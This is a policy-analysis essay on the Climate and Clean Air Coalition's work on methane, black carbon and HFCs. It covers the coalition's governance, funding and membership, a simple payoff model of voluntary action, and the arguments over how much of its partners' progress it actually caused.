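# What the Climate and Clean Air Coalition achieved on methane, black carbon and HFCs, and what it suggests for narrow coalitions on AI risks

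## The coalition and the pollutants it was founded to cut

The Climate and Clean Air Coalition is a voluntary partnership of governments, international organisations and non-governmental groups. It works to cut short-lived climate pollutants, which warm the climate and stay in the air for between a few days and a few decades. Six governments and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded it in 2012. It has a secretariat in Paris and a trust fund that pays for projects in developing countries, but it cannot compel anyone to act.

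It is also a fairly long-running example of a narrow coalition, a voluntary group of states and organisations that works on one technically defined problem. This approach appeals to people who think a global treaty would come too late, and it seems to suit some AI risks. Whether it is worth copying depends on what the coalition changed. Supporters credit the coalition with speeding up a treaty amendment on refrigerant gases, a global pledge on methane and dozens of national plans. Sceptics answer that national policy would have produced most of this anyway, or that the coalition targets the wrong pollutants.

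### Four pollutants, and why cutting them acts fast

| Pollutant | Main human sources | Time in the air | Warming so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | Livestock and rice; oil, gas and coal; landfills and sewage | About 12 years | About 0.5°C |
| Ground-level ozone | No direct source; it forms in sunlight from methane and other gases | Hours to weeks | About 0.2°C, partly counted under methane |
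| Black carbon | Diesel engines, household stoves, brick kilns, open burning | Days to weeks | About 0.1°C, very uncertain |
| HFCs | Refrigerators, air conditioners, foams, aerosols | Years to a few decades for most | A few hundredths of a degree |

The warming figures are rounded from the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, and cover the period from pre-industrial times to the 2010s. Carbon dioxide accounts for roughly 0.8°C of warming over the same period.

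Methane is by far the largest of the four. Farming produces about 40% of human-caused methane emissions, fossil fuels about 35% and waste about 20%. A tonne of methane warms the planet about 80 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over twenty years. Ground-level ozone damages lungs and crops. It forms in the air from other gases, including methane, and is not emitted directly, so governments can reduce it only by cutting those gases.

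Black carbon is the light-absorbing part of soot, left over when fuel, wood or waste burns incompletely. It absorbs sunlight in the air and darkens snow and ice where it lands. The same fires also release paler particles that reflect sunlight and cool the planet. This is a large part of why the estimate of black carbon's warming effect is so uncertain, though its harm to health is much less in doubt.

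HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons) are man-made gases that industry adopted to replace chemicals destroying the ozone layer. They have caused little warming so far. The worry in 2012 was that they would cause much more, because demand for cooling was rising quickly and the most common HFC, HFC-134a, traps over 1,400 times as much heat over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

The coalition now often uses the looser term "super pollutants". In its *CCAC assessments*, for instance, the term also covers nitrous oxide, which lasts in the atmosphere for more than a hundred years.

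Cutting these substances slows warming sooner than cutting carbon dioxide because they leave the air faster. A good part of every tonne of carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so warming follows the total ever emitted, and a country that halves its emissions still adds to that total. Methane breaks down at a rate proportional to the amount present, so with steady emissions *E* and a lifetime *τ*, the stock settles at *E* × *τ*. If emissions fall by a third and stay there, the stock eventually falls by a third too, and the remaining gap shrinks as e^(−t/τ). With a lifetime of 12 years, about 63% of the fall happens within 12 years and about 81% within 20. Black carbon clears within weeks. Temperature responds more slowly because the oceans hold heat, but the difference should show within a decade or two.

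Another, more practical reason is that carbon dioxide comes from equipment with long replacement times. Johan Kuylenstierna, a member of the coalition's scientific panel, made this point at a 2016 meeting, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in *18th Working Group of the Climate and Clean Air Coalition* (2016). A power station runs for forty years, but a repair crew can fix a leaking valve in an afternoon.

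However, delaying a methane cut by twenty years causes extra warming over those years but has little effect a century later. Delaying cuts in carbon dioxide causes lasting warming. Much of the later argument over priorities depends on this difference.

### The 2011 assessment

The coalition grew out of a study published in 2011 by UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency. The *Integrated Assessment of Black Carbon and Tropospheric Ozone* ("tropospheric" means in the lower atmosphere) ranked existing control techniques by their net effect on warming, so a measure ranked lower if it would remove cooling particles along with the soot. It selected 16 measures, all already in use somewhere.

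Seven of the 16 act on methane:

- capturing gas from coal mines
- recovering gas that oil and gas producers would otherwise vent, and fixing leaks at their sites
- repairing long-distance pipelines
- separating organic waste and collecting landfill gas
- upgrading sewage treatment
- digesting manure in closed tanks
- draining rice paddies from time to time instead of keeping them flooded

The other nine measures target black carbon. They include fitting diesel vehicles with particle filters, taking the dirtiest vehicles off the road, switching to cleaner stoves for cooking and heating, modernizing brick kilns and coke ovens, and banning the burning of crop waste in fields.

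If implemented worldwide, the package would cut methane emissions by about 40% and black carbon emissions by about 80% by 2030, compared with projected 2030 emissions without the measures. Because methane emissions were projected to rise, they would have fallen by much less than 40% from their level at the time. UNEP and WMO estimated that the package would avoid about half a degree of warming by 2050, but other scientists have since disputed that figure.

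HFCs were added through a separate UNEP report, *HFCs: A Critical Link in Protecting Climate and the Ozone Layer*. The coalition counts both this report and the 2011 assessment as part of the basis for its work.

Most of the measures in the assessment bring local benefits, such as cleaner air and better harvests, and some of them save fuel or produce gas to sell. A government could therefore want them whatever its neighbours did, which is rarely true of cuts in carbon dioxide.

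### The founding, outside the UN talks

On 16 February 2012 Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, launched the coalition in Washington with Bangladesh, Canada, Ghana, Mexico, Sweden and UNEP. She promised "a targeted, practical, and highly energetic global campaign", as quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ) in *U.S. Leads New Coalition to Curb 'Short-Lived' Climate Pollution*. According to the same notice, black carbon, methane and HFCs together caused more than a third of current warming. That share relied on higher estimates of black carbon's warming effect than the IPCC now gives.

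The United States presented the move as a response to the world doing too little, as Carmichael reported in *US launches new coalition to fight climate change* (2012). The UN climate talks run by consensus among nearly two hundred parties. Two months earlier, in Durban, those parties had agreed to write a new treaty by 2015 that would apply only from 2020. Black carbon and ozone also fitted the UN system badly, because the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force, covered neither. A voluntary partnership also needed no ratification, which mattered in Washington because the Senate had never approved Kyoto.

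The founders did not want to replace the UN talks, and partners have since tried to keep the coalition's role separate from them. At the 2016 meeting Drew Shindell, who chairs the scientific panel, presented a draft proposal for a second global goal, to halve the rate of warming over the next 25 years. It would have required cuts by 2030 of 75% in black carbon, 25% in methane and 100% in HFCs. The reception was mixed, and several leading members preferred to keep targets out of the coalition. Norway replied that targets should be discussed under the UN climate convention, and Canada thought short-term targets could distract from the Paris Agreement. The United States feared interference with the HFC negotiations then under way, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

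### How the coalition works

Governments and organisations that join the coalition become partners and commit to "meaningful action" on the four pollutants at home and abroad, according to the coalition's *Our partners*. Joining creates no legal duty, and each partner judges what counts as meaningful. In 2016 a task team was still recommending that partners make their intentions clear in advance.

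Ministers and heads of partner organisations meet once a year to give political direction, as the coalition explains in *Ministerial*. All the partners also meet at a separate annual meeting. Between meetings, a board makes most of the decisions, including those on funding. It has two co-chairs and up to ten other states or regional bodies, which the partners elect for two-year terms. Two international organisations, two non-governmental groups and the chair of the scientific panel also sit on the board without a vote. In August 2026 the coalition listed Brazil and the United Kingdom as co-chairs, with Canada, the European Commission, Ghana, Ireland, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Norway, the Philippines and Switzerland in the other ten seats.

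The scientific panel advises on evidence and contributes to the large assessments. UNEP hosts the secretariat and the trust fund only as an administrator, and the partners set the strategy (the coalition's *Governance*). Each year the secretariat drafts a work plan and budget, the board endorses them, and all the partners approve them. For 2026 the partners did so through a written no-objection procedure, in which silence counts as consent (the coalition's *Work Plan and Budget 2026*). The secretariat also serves the Global Methane Pledge, a 2021 promise by more than a hundred countries to cut the world's methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030.

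Most of the money goes on technical help. Typical projects have been methane roadmaps, which are national studies of methane sources, possible cuts and their costs, and advice on national climate pledges (NDCs), the plans that parties to the Paris Agreement have to submit. From 2026 the coalition is folding much of this into one programme, the Super Pollutant Country Action Accelerator, which pays for a team inside a government for three years and for expert help on laws and regulations. The first seven countries are Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa.

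### Who belongs and who does not

The coalition grew quickly at first, from six country partners to 28 in its first year, according to John Kerry, Clinton's successor, in a press release from UNEP (2013). It had 50 by September 2016 and 91 state partners by February 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Climate and Clean Air Coalition (CCAC)*. The coalition's *Annual Report 2025* puts the total at 102 at the end of that year, after Indonesia, South Africa, Angola and others had joined. That total includes 99 countries and three regional bodies: the European Commission, the African Union Commission and the West African bloc ECOWAS.

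The coalition's list of *State partners* includes India, Russia, Brazil and the United States, but not China, which emits more methane than any other country. It also omits Iran, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Turkmenistan and Venezuela, all large producers of oil or gas. China seems willing to work on the problem without joining the coalition. It sent observers to the 2016 meeting, and in November 2026 it hosted a summit on methane and similar gases with Britain and Brazil, the coalition's co-chairs, according to Xinhua's *COP31 summit mobilizes over 480 mln USD to curb methane, super pollutants* (2026).

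The coalition puts its partners' share of global emissions at both about 70% and about 60% in the same annual report. Elsewhere it claims that they represent 50% of the world's potential for cuts, which is a different quantity. I would not rely on any of these numbers, because all of a partner's emissions count towards the share whether or not it does anything to cut them.

### The money

The coalition began with modest contributions of US$6 million from the United States, US$3 million from Canada and US$1.7 million from Sweden. From 2012 to 2021 the trust fund raised US$96 million from 20 donors, led by Norway (US$21.9 million), Canada (US$20.4 million) and the United States (US$18.2 million), according to the coalition's *CCAC Trust Fund 2012-2021*. In those years it allocated US$65 million to projects and US$19 million to meetings, advocacy and the secretariat.

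In September 2016 the coalition's secretariat told partners that it was US$55 million short of what it needed for a five-year plan running to the end of 2020. That shortfall is more than half of the total the fund raised in its first decade.

Budgets have since grown. The coalition reports a 2025 budget of US$25.02 million, while its *Work Plan and Budget 2025* lists US$25.9 million. The 2026 work plan totals US$40.85 million, and the coalition's *CCAC Trust Fund* gives an annual budget of US$43 million. The new accelerator explains most of the increase. The coalition is seeking US$150 million for it in grants and matching finance, to support at least 30 countries by 2030, or about US$5 million per country.

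The accelerator is still well short of its funding target. At the UN climate conference in November 2025, Ireland, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the Quadrature Climate Foundation and other donors announced US$11 million for the coalition. A year later, the summit that China co-hosted raised US$25 million for the accelerator. Even if all of the first sum also went to the accelerator, the two would cover just under a quarter of the target. The 2026 summit also drew more than US$480 million in philanthropic commitments for work on methane and similar gases, Xinhua reported. The coalition is a small funder in a field that now has many others, which makes its own effect harder to identify.

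### Where the United States stands

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from 66 international bodies (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The list includes the UN climate convention and the IPCC, but not the coalition or its host, UNEP. Trump wrote that his review of further findings "remains ongoing", so either may still be added.

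The United States was still listed as a partner in June 2026, but it has stepped back from running the coalition. It was co-chair from 2021 to 2025 and had no seat on the board by August 2026.

Its position as a donor is less clear. The coalition's page *United States of America* lists US$18.2 million in contributions, exactly the country's total for 2012 to 2021. Yet the coalition also thanks the United States, without giving an amount, among the donors to its current strategy, which began in 2022. The United States therefore probably paid something after 2021, but it is unclear whether any of that came after the change of government in January 2025.

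Because the coalition is voluntary, a partner that loses interest can stop attending and stop paying but remain on the list of partners. A government that wants to leave a treaty has to give formal notice.

### Terms for judging results

Terms from programme evaluation help distinguish between different kinds of claims about the coalition. Suppose it pays for a course for 100 brick kiln owners. The course is an *output*, something the programme itself produces. If 40 of the owners then rebuild their kilns to burn less coal, that is an *outcome*, a change in what other people do. The *impact* is the resulting change in emissions, warming or health, in this case less soot over the town and fewer sick children.

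The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the course. Perhaps coal was getting more expensive and 25 of the 40 would have rebuilt anyway. The coalition's *contribution* is then 15 kilns, plus any time gained if the course led some of the other 25 to rebuild sooner. An evaluator can count the 100 and the 40 but has to estimate the 25, which nobody can observe, for example from similar owners in a district that had no course.

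## The view that the coalition speeds up national action

Supporters of the coalition think that many governments would gain from cutting these pollutants but do not know it, or lack the staff and start-up money to act. In their view, some science, political attention and a small grant can bring a law forward by years. Because this is mostly a claim about speed, it is fairly plausible but also hard to check.

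Most of the people who make this case work for the coalition or with it, so they know its work firsthand but also have reasons to speak well of it. Its co-chairs, Adalberto Maluf of Brazil and Katie White of the United Kingdom, wrote in its 2025 annual report that it had moved these pollutants "from the margins of climate policy into the center of global attention". UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, told ministers that a "small coalition of the willing" had become "a large coalition of the active" (Andersen (2025), in *Accelerating action on super pollutants for a resilient planet*). The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, a Washington advocacy group that helped found the coalition and sits on its board, praises its ability to "translate super-pollutant climate pledges into action", according to the coalition's account of its 2025 ministerial meeting.

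### From a study to a law

The coalition's secretariat explains in *Our approach* that science gives decision-makers the confidence to act, political leadership sustains their commitments, and funding helps turn those commitments into policies and investment. Its accounts of particular countries show more concretely how this should work.

It starts with research that draws attention to a neglected pollutant. The coalition's *Science policy* says that little was known before 2011 about how pollutants other than carbon dioxide warm the planet. That is too strong for methane and HFCs, which governments had included in the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but it is fairer for black carbon and for what individual governments knew about their own emissions. In the coalition's *A Decade of National Planning and Institutional Strengthening* (2022), Chris Malley of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who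 has worked on the coalition's planning projects, recalled that ten years earlier many countries did not know how much they emitted or what the main sources were.

Next, a minister or senior official has to take the matter up. John Henry Melo Pineda, who coordinated the update of Colombia's NDC, said that the country's top decision-makers had until recently not known about black carbon. He credited the coalition with changing this, saying that "without its help we wouldn't be talking about black carbon goals". His account is some evidence that the coalition made a difference, because he was involved in the process, although the coalition chose to publish it.

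A grant then pays for an inventory of the country's emissions by source, and for a plan. The grants are small. Between 2022 and 2025 the coalition committed US$51 million to 196 projects, or about US$260,000 each. In Ghana, officials from the transport, energy, land, finance and health ministries and the national planning commission agreed on a set of data and used planning software to estimate what each measure would achieve. Daniel Benefor of Ghana's Environmental Protection Agency said they needed this agreement early because the same ministries would later have to take responsibility for the results and write the policies. In the Maldives, the coalition paid to set up an air quality division in the environment ministry, then worked with it on the country's first national plan for air pollutants.

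On this view, the plan should then become policy. The Maldives put 22 of its plan's 28 measures into its NDC. Côte d'Ivoire reused the analysis behind its plan when it revised its NDC. The Philippines reported at the 2025 ministerial meeting that its new plan had already informed the methane part of its NDC update. Colombia promised to cut black carbon by 40% between 2014 and 2030. A director at its environment ministry said half of this would come from measures against greenhouse gases and half from extra measures aimed at soot. If Colombia would have taken the greenhouse gas measures anyway, the coalition contributed at most about half of the promised cut, even if it gets full credit for the soot measures.

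But an NDC is only a promise, and there is less evidence that the coalition helps countries turn plans into laws. The coalition lists 14 national plans and 23 methane roadmaps from projects completed under its current strategy, but only four new or improved policies and regulations. It expects its whole portfolio to lead to 37 new or stronger laws and regulations by 2028. Some delay is natural, since plans have to come first.

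Finally, larger funders should pay for what the plan recommends. The coalition calls its money "catalytic", meaning that it should help attract funding from national budgets, development banks and private investors. Supporters acknowledge that this is difficult. Benefor said in 2022 that Ghana was looking for the resources to carry out its plan, and that the benefits would not arrive without them. Seraphine Haeussling, a programme manager at the coalition, named access to finance and monitoring results as the two main challenges of the coming decade.

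The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that backs the coalition's work, thinks the form of support was partly to blame. Grants for single projects end, so governments struggle to build lasting expertise, and each new application takes time away from the work. The agency argues in *The Super Pollutant Country Action Accelerator* (2026) that the new accelerator can fix this. The accelerator pays for the three-year team and supports four or five technical projects per country, in at least three sectors. The agency also wants it to help countries apply to larger funds, such as the UN-backed Green Climate Fund for developing countries. A less generous reading is that, after more than a decade, too many plans had still not been carried out.

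### Why these pollutants might suit a small group

Victor, Zaelke and Ramanathan (2015) make the fullest scholarly case for this view in *Soot and short-lived pollutants provide political opportunity*. David Victor is a political scientist and Veerabhadran Ramanathan is a climate scientist. Durwood Zaelke heads IGSD, so the article is not entirely an outside view.

Supporters of this view begin with what politicians gain from acting. The main benefits of cutting carbon dioxide arrive decades after today's leaders have left office, and mostly go to other countries. Cuts in short-lived pollutants work sooner and bring local benefits, above all less of the air pollution that kills about seven million people a year worldwide. Luis Fernando Victor Gallardo, who modelled emissions for Costa Rica with the coalition, similarly argued that a small country contributes little to climate change, so it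 needs some other reason to act.

The technology exists too, as the 2011 assessment showed. Victor and colleagues estimated that this technology could cut methane by 30%, black carbon by 75% and the most potent HFCs by nearly 100%. California had halved its black carbon, along with several ozone-forming pollutants, in two decades. The law article *Building an Effective Climate Regime* also notes that governments have regulated air pollution for much longer than carbon dioxide.

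If the benefits at home cover the cost of cutting a pollutant, a country doesn't need to wait for a treaty that binds everyone else. This connects the case for the coalition to an older argument by Keohane and Victor (2010), who wrote in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* that efforts to build one comprehensive climate treaty were unlikely to succeed. They called the loosely connected set of separate agreements and institutions that already existed a "regime complex". They thought such a set could adapt more easily than any comprehensive treaty that was politically possible, which matters when nobody is sure what will work.

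Victor and colleagues apply this idea to soot and methane. They describe a kind of experiment in which governments, companies and campaign groups try different approaches in different places, find out which are technically feasible and which win political support, and copy the successes. Outside experts review what each country has promised and done, as they do under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. A group is useful even if every member acts for selfish reasons, because copying a method, such as one for measuring kiln emissions, costs much less than developing it.

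Decades of inaction had damaged the credibility of climate talks, which made companies reluctant to invest in cleaner technology, and their reluctance made political action harder. The authors hope that quick successes with soot or methane could reverse this cycle and give governments the confidence to tackle carbon dioxide. This wider effect is probably the hardest part of their argument to test.

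The scholarly support is qualified. Keohane (2010), in a lecture also titled *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, said a regime complex could foster "innovation clubs", but he thought a comprehensive system would be better if it were achievable. He and Victor also set standards for a regime complex, including effectiveness and accountability. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, the climate arrangements of the time fell short of those standards. Both works predate the coalition, so they give a reason to expect that something like it could work, but no evidence that it did.

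In *Preparing the playing field*, Unger and Thielges (2021) studied the coalition, the G20 and another climate group. They concluded that all three contribute mainly by preparing for emission cuts, through raising awareness, coordinating different actors and building networks. This supports the early steps in the coalition's account of how it speeds up national action more than the later ones.

### A worked example

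Suppose there are eleven identical countries, and each can make one cut in pollution. The cut costs the country 10 and brings 12 in benefits at home, such as better health, bigger harvests and gas to sell. It also brings 3 to each of the other ten countries, or 30 in total. The table shows what one country ends up with, and what changes if the home benefit is 4 instead of 12.

| What happens | Home benefit of 12 | Home benefit of 4 |
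|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country acts | +2 | −6 |
| Everyone acts | +32 | +24 |
| Everyone acts except this country | +30 | +30 |

With a home benefit of 12, the country is better off by 2 if it acts, whatever the others do. It doesn't need a treaty, and it has no reason to worry about free riders (countries that benefit from others' cuts without making their own). A voluntary partnership can work under these conditions because no one has to force countries to act.

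With a home benefit of 4, the country loses 6 by acting, again whatever the others do. So every country stays out and gets 0, although each would get 24 if everyone acted. The cut is worth making for the world, since it costs 10 and brings 34. In general, voluntary action works when the home benefit exceeds the cost, and fails when the cost lies between the home benefit and the total benefit.

Making the group smaller does not solve this by itself. If four countries act together, each gets 4 − 10 + 9 = 3, which beats doing nothing. But any one of them could get 9 by quitting while the other three carried on. The group therefore needs a way to penalize quitting, and the coalition has none. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, note that a dominant country or a small group can most easily provide a global benefit, but that no such group can readily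 do so for the climate. The two largest emitters, China and the United States, together produced only about a third of the world's net emissions.

Other countries could instead pay the reluctant one to make the cut. They gain 30 from it, so they could pay 7 and still gain 23. The Montreal Protocol's fund supports developing countries in this way, and donors agreed to give it almost US$1 billion for 2024 to 2026. The coalition's grants are far too small to do the same.

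The example treats a country as a single person, but the costs and benefits can fall on different people. A brick kiln owner may have to pay the cost of 10 while families who live downwind receive the benefit of 12. The government then has to regulate or compensate the owner, and a net national gain does not make that easy.

The pollutants also differ more than the general argument implies. Black carbon does much of its harm near its source, so it fits the first column of the table best. Methane spreads around the world before it helps to form ozone, so a country receives only a small part of the health benefit from its own cuts. The clearest domestic gain from cutting methane is the captured gas a country can sell, which applies to leaking pipelines but hardly at all to cattle. Cutting HFCs benefits a country mainly through more efficient cooling equipment, which saves electricity.

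### Why a country would need help with something that pays

If a country is already better off by 2 when it acts, it is not obvious why it needs a coalition. Supporters answer that governments often fail to do things that would benefit them. According to UNEP's summary of *Hidden assets*, a 2026 assessment of 25 measures on climate and air quality, the chief obstacles are often institutional rather than technical or economic. In the full assessment, UNEP estimates a return of about fifteen times the investment, with the gains going "first, and fastest" to countries that act early. The coalition's trust fund helped pay for the assessment. The estimate does not apply to short-lived pollutants alone, because the 25 measures include a shift to renewable energy.

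To fit this answer into the example, suppose the country must also spend 3 on an inventory, staff and legal drafting before it can act. Its net benefit falls from +2 to −1, so it does nothing. A grant of 3 brings it back to +2, and the world gets benefits of 42 for a total cost of 13. Or suppose the energy ministry sees only the 4 it would earn from captured gas, because nobody has counted the 8 in better health. A study that counted the health benefits could change its decision. Benefor described something like this in Ghana, where ministries had looked at the development benefits of their policies but had never thought of assessing the side benefits for air and climate.

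This is the best case for small grants, but with a home benefit of 4, the same grant still leaves the country 6 worse off. The coalition should therefore do best with cuts whose home benefits nearly cover their cost, which are also the cuts a government is most likely to make eventually without help.

### What should follow if supporters are right

If the coalition speeds up national action, countries that received its help should have passed laws on these pollutants earlier than similar countries that received none, and those laws should have come after the help began. Where a ministry had drafted its law before the first grant arrived, the coalition probably contributed little.

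The contents of national plans should also differ. Andersen said in 2025 that 84% of countries' latest NDCs included methane measures in at least one major sector, and that the coalition had played a key role for many of them. But methane is now so common in these plans that including it is weak evidence of the coalition's influence. In the year to March 2022, 60 partners submitted new or updated NDCs. All 60 covered methane, although the coalition had by then funded such work in only 17 countries. Only 12 included black carbon, so a black carbon target is better evidence, especially where officials can trace it to a particular inventory.

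If this view is right, progress should be fastest where cuts bring a country large domestic benefits, as with sooty kilns near cities or leaks of gas that could be sold, and slowest where those benefits are small, as with cattle. Equally fast cuts where the benefits are small would need another explanation. Larger funders should also be paying for measures that first appeared in plans the coalition supported.

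National action must ultimately reduce emissions. Victor and colleagues set this test themselves, writing that flexible, decentralised efforts must produce "tangible reductions in climate stress" and not become new excuses for inaction. A country with a good inventory, an endorsed plan and an ambitious NDC would fail the test if there were as much soot in its air as before.

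## The view that the results belong to national policy, and how to test it

Cleaner air would not show that the coalition made a difference either, because the government might have cleaned it up without help. Sceptics can accept that the coalition's partners have passed useful laws and still think that most of those laws would have passed anyway. Even a well-run coalition that publishes sound science and organises excellent courses could change very little if it mostly helps governments that have already decided to act.

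### Willing governments join

Countries join the coalition by choice, usually because someone in government already cares about methane or dirty air. That concern would probably have led to some action anyway, a problem evaluators call self-selection. Mexico, one of the founders, is an example. IISD's *16th Meeting of the Climate and Clean Air Coalition* (2015) reports that Mexico's delegate told the other partners in Kathmandu that action on these pollutants was legally binding in Mexico. The coalition was three years old by then, but Mexico presumably cared about the problem before helping to found it. Mexico would therefore look good in any list of partners' achievements, even if it had gained little from membership.

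Suppose, for illustration, that partners cut their black carbon emissions by 12% in the decade after joining, while other countries cut theirs by 5%, a gap of 7 percentage points. If the partners were already 5 points ahead in the decade before they joined, membership explains only about 2 of the 7. Even those 2 points may not be due to membership, since a country may join just after electing a government that would have acted faster than the last one anyway.

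Self-selection can also make the coalition look worse than it is. Some governments join because their cities are badly polluted and their ministries are understaffed. Without help, those countries would probably have done worse than others, so keeping pace could be a success. Which effect is larger probably varies from country to country. *How Do Domestic Politics Shape Participation in Transnational Climate Governance?* (Roger, Hale and Andonova, 2015) addresses a similar question for bodies other than national governments.

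### Little money and many claimants

*Climate and Clean Air Coalition*, an entry in the CoAct research database of climate initiatives, lists 54 countries where the coalition has worked. The coalition's project money from 2012 to 2021 averages about US$120,000 per year for each of those countries, enough to pay for a few specialists but not for a sewage works. The Montreal Protocol's fund now has about fifty times as much to spend each year as the coalition spent on projects in an average year of that period.

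National governments, companies and larger funders therefore have to provide most of the money for actual emission cuts, and they will want credit too. In a hypothetical case, a rule that makes landfills capture their methane saves 10,000 tonnes a year. The environment ministry drafted it, a development bank lent money for the equipment, a foreign donor paid for engineers, the coalition funded the study of methane sources, and a campaign group won over parliament. If all five report the full saving, their reports add up to 50,000 tonnes a year.

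If the rule needed all five organisations, each can truthfully say that the full 10,000 tonnes a year depended on it. Conversely, if two donors had each offered to pay for the study, and either offer would have been enough, neither donor made a difference on its own, although the country did need one of them. Contributions measured against a counterfactual don't have to add up to the total, so nobody should sum them across organisations.

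Researchers who add up the effects of many initiatives try to correct for some of this. NewClimate Institute's *Global climate action from cities, regions, and businesses* (2019) distinguishes four ways in which initiatives overlap:

- a city with a target may lie inside a region that also has one
- two initiatives may target the same emissions
- one company or government may belong to several initiatives
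- an initiative that covers the whole economy may overlap with one for a single sector

The coalition overlaps with all three networks of cities and regions in that analysis. *Global climate action from cities, regions, and businesses* (Kuramochi, Smit and colleagues, 2021) lists 297 initiatives, with separate entries for the coalition and for its programmes on agriculture, HFCs and city waste. Its calculation of emission cuts includes the coalition as a whole but not the separate programmes. Using the number of initiatives to measure the amount of climate action would count some of this work more than once.

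### What the estimates of potential measure

The largest figures cited for the coalition are estimates of what would happen if its partners met its goals. NewClimate Institute chose the coalition and 16 other initiatives from more than 300 because they had measurable targets and seemed likely to be carried out. It assumed that the coalition's 65 state partners at the time would cut their methane emissions to 26% below the 2005 level by 2030. This would reduce emissions in 2030 by the equivalent of 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide compared with the policies governments already had, but by only 0.4 billion compared with their national climate pledges.

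This is probably the most useful number for the sceptics, because two-thirds of the apparent effect disappears if governments keep their existing pledges. But it is rough, because the researchers lacked data on methane and assumed that the pledges would reduce it by the same percentage as carbon dioxide. The coalition also helps governments write these pledges, so subtracting everything in them may remove part of the coalition's own contribution.

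NewClimate Institute also credited the coalition with the cuts in HFCs expected from the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol that phases them down. It estimated these cuts at about 360 million tonnes a year by 2030, including cuts in countries outside the coalition. Crediting the coalition with them is generous, since the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the amendment and the coalition has no power to make treaties. Judging how much the coalition helped those parties would require looking at the history of the negotiations.

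Two years later, Kuramochi and colleagues estimated the coalition's potential at 2.2 billion tonnes, up from 1.4 billion in the earlier edition. They included six more state partners and used newer projections, but they also assumed a tougher methane target of 40% below the 2010 level. An initiative can raise such an estimate by announcing a bolder target, even if it cuts no emissions.

*Correcting course*, which uses the same general approach to study 17 initiatives, estimates that full success would cut global emissions in 2030 by 18 to 21 billion tonnes beyond the cuts from national policies, or about a third of the total. The calculation assumes that the initiatives meet all their goals and don't displace other climate action. Displacement is a risk with small grants, because a ministry may delay its own study while it waits for someone else to pay for one. Unger, in *Climate club politics*,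 warns that politicians and academics often overlook the gap between the idealised potential of climate clubs (small groups of countries or other actors) and what they achieve.

### What studies of performance found

In *Transnational Climate Governance Initiatives*, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2017) checked 109 transnational climate initiatives for four features: a target for cutting emissions, incentives to cut them, a baseline for measuring cuts, and a procedure for monitoring and verifying them. About half had none of the four, and fewer than 15% had three or more. Many existed only for networking. Michaelowa and Michaelowa concluded that such initiatives could not be expected to make up for weak national pledges. Initiatives steered by governments or international organisations did better on average, which is mildly encouraging for the coalition.

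The coalition would not have scored full marks in its early years. Its grants offered some incentive, but at the Kathmandu meeting partners were still calling for baselines and working out how to collect data on results.

A less demanding test is whether an initiative does the kind of work it promised. Chan, Falkner and colleagues (2016), in *Effective and geographically balanced?*, applied this test to 52 climate actions launched at a UN summit in 2014. They assigned each action up to three functions from a list of 12, such as training or funding, then looked for matching outputs. An action meant to train people, for example, should have produced courses or manuals. After about a year, 29% had outputs matching all their functions and another 36% had outputs matching some. Only 44% had any arrangement for monitoring. Four of the 14 that aimed to raise or provide money had done so. The coalition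 had its own commitments at that summit, so some of its programmes may be among the 52.

These early results were better than those of the partnerships launched at a 2002 UN summit, 43% of which were still performing poorly after eight years. But Chan, Hale and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of orchestrated climate action from five years of summits*, compared 276 initiatives and found that those linked to more recent summits performed no better than those linked to earlier ones, according to a summary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

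The coalition does well on this measure. Its CoAct entry, last updated in 2025, gives it 0.85 out of 1 for matching outputs to functions, 0.98 for accountability, 0.76 for capacity and 0.43 for inclusiveness. The accountability score is based on factors such as annual reports, a governing body and numerical targets. The low inclusiveness score means that the coalition's leaders and advisers aren't very representative of its members and the places where it works. The CoAct Database treats matching outputs as necessary but not sufficient for environmental results. The coalition's high output score therefore rules out the crudest criticism, that it produced nothing and so could hardly have changed anything. But a well-run organisation that only helped governments do what they had already decided to do would get the same score.

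### The supporters' reply

Supporters say the coalition should be judged by whether a law came earlier, or was stronger, because of its work. They think critics are wrong to ask how many tonnes it cut with its own money, because its role is to speed up action by others. Three research groups that study climate initiatives, ACHIEVE, BioCAM4 and CAMDA (2025), took a similar view in a submission to the UN climate convention. They argued that voluntary climate action should help governments carry out agreed goals faster, and should be "catalytic" by inspiring others to act and helping to raise ambition.

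This is a good answer to the argument about money. Drafting a methane rule costs very little compared with the size of the industry it regulates, so a small budget can have a large effect. But it doesn't address self-selection, because a willing government might have passed the same law at the same time without the coalition.

The claim that the coalition is "catalytic" could also become impossible to disprove. If every law passed after a grant counts as a success, and every country without a law is still at an early stage, no result could count against the coalition. Partners were aware of part of this problem in 2015. IISD reported that one participant suggested separating changes the coalition had caused directly from those it had caused indirectly, and presenting its work through stories. Stories can be good evidence if they include dates, drafts and the people who opposed the change,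 but are closer to publicity without those details.

### Four tests

**Timing.** If the coalition caused a change, the government should have decided to act after receiving the coalition's help. That decision can come years before a law takes effect, so a law that passes six months after a grant was probably well under way already. A law that follows a grant is only weak evidence of the coalition's influence, because governments often apply for help with laws they already plan to pass. If the government decided before receiving any help, the coalition can at most have improved the details or sped up the final stages.

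One test is whether a law uses the coalition's wording, its method for estimating emissions, or data from an inventory it paid for. Such evidence is informative because joining an initiative often leaves no trace in a country's policies. Kuramochi, Deneault and Chan found that most governments that signed up to the initiatives launched at the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow did not mention them in their updated pledges. But a borrowed method shows only that the coalition influenced the content of a policy. Officials may have used its software because it was free and suited a plan they had to write anyway.

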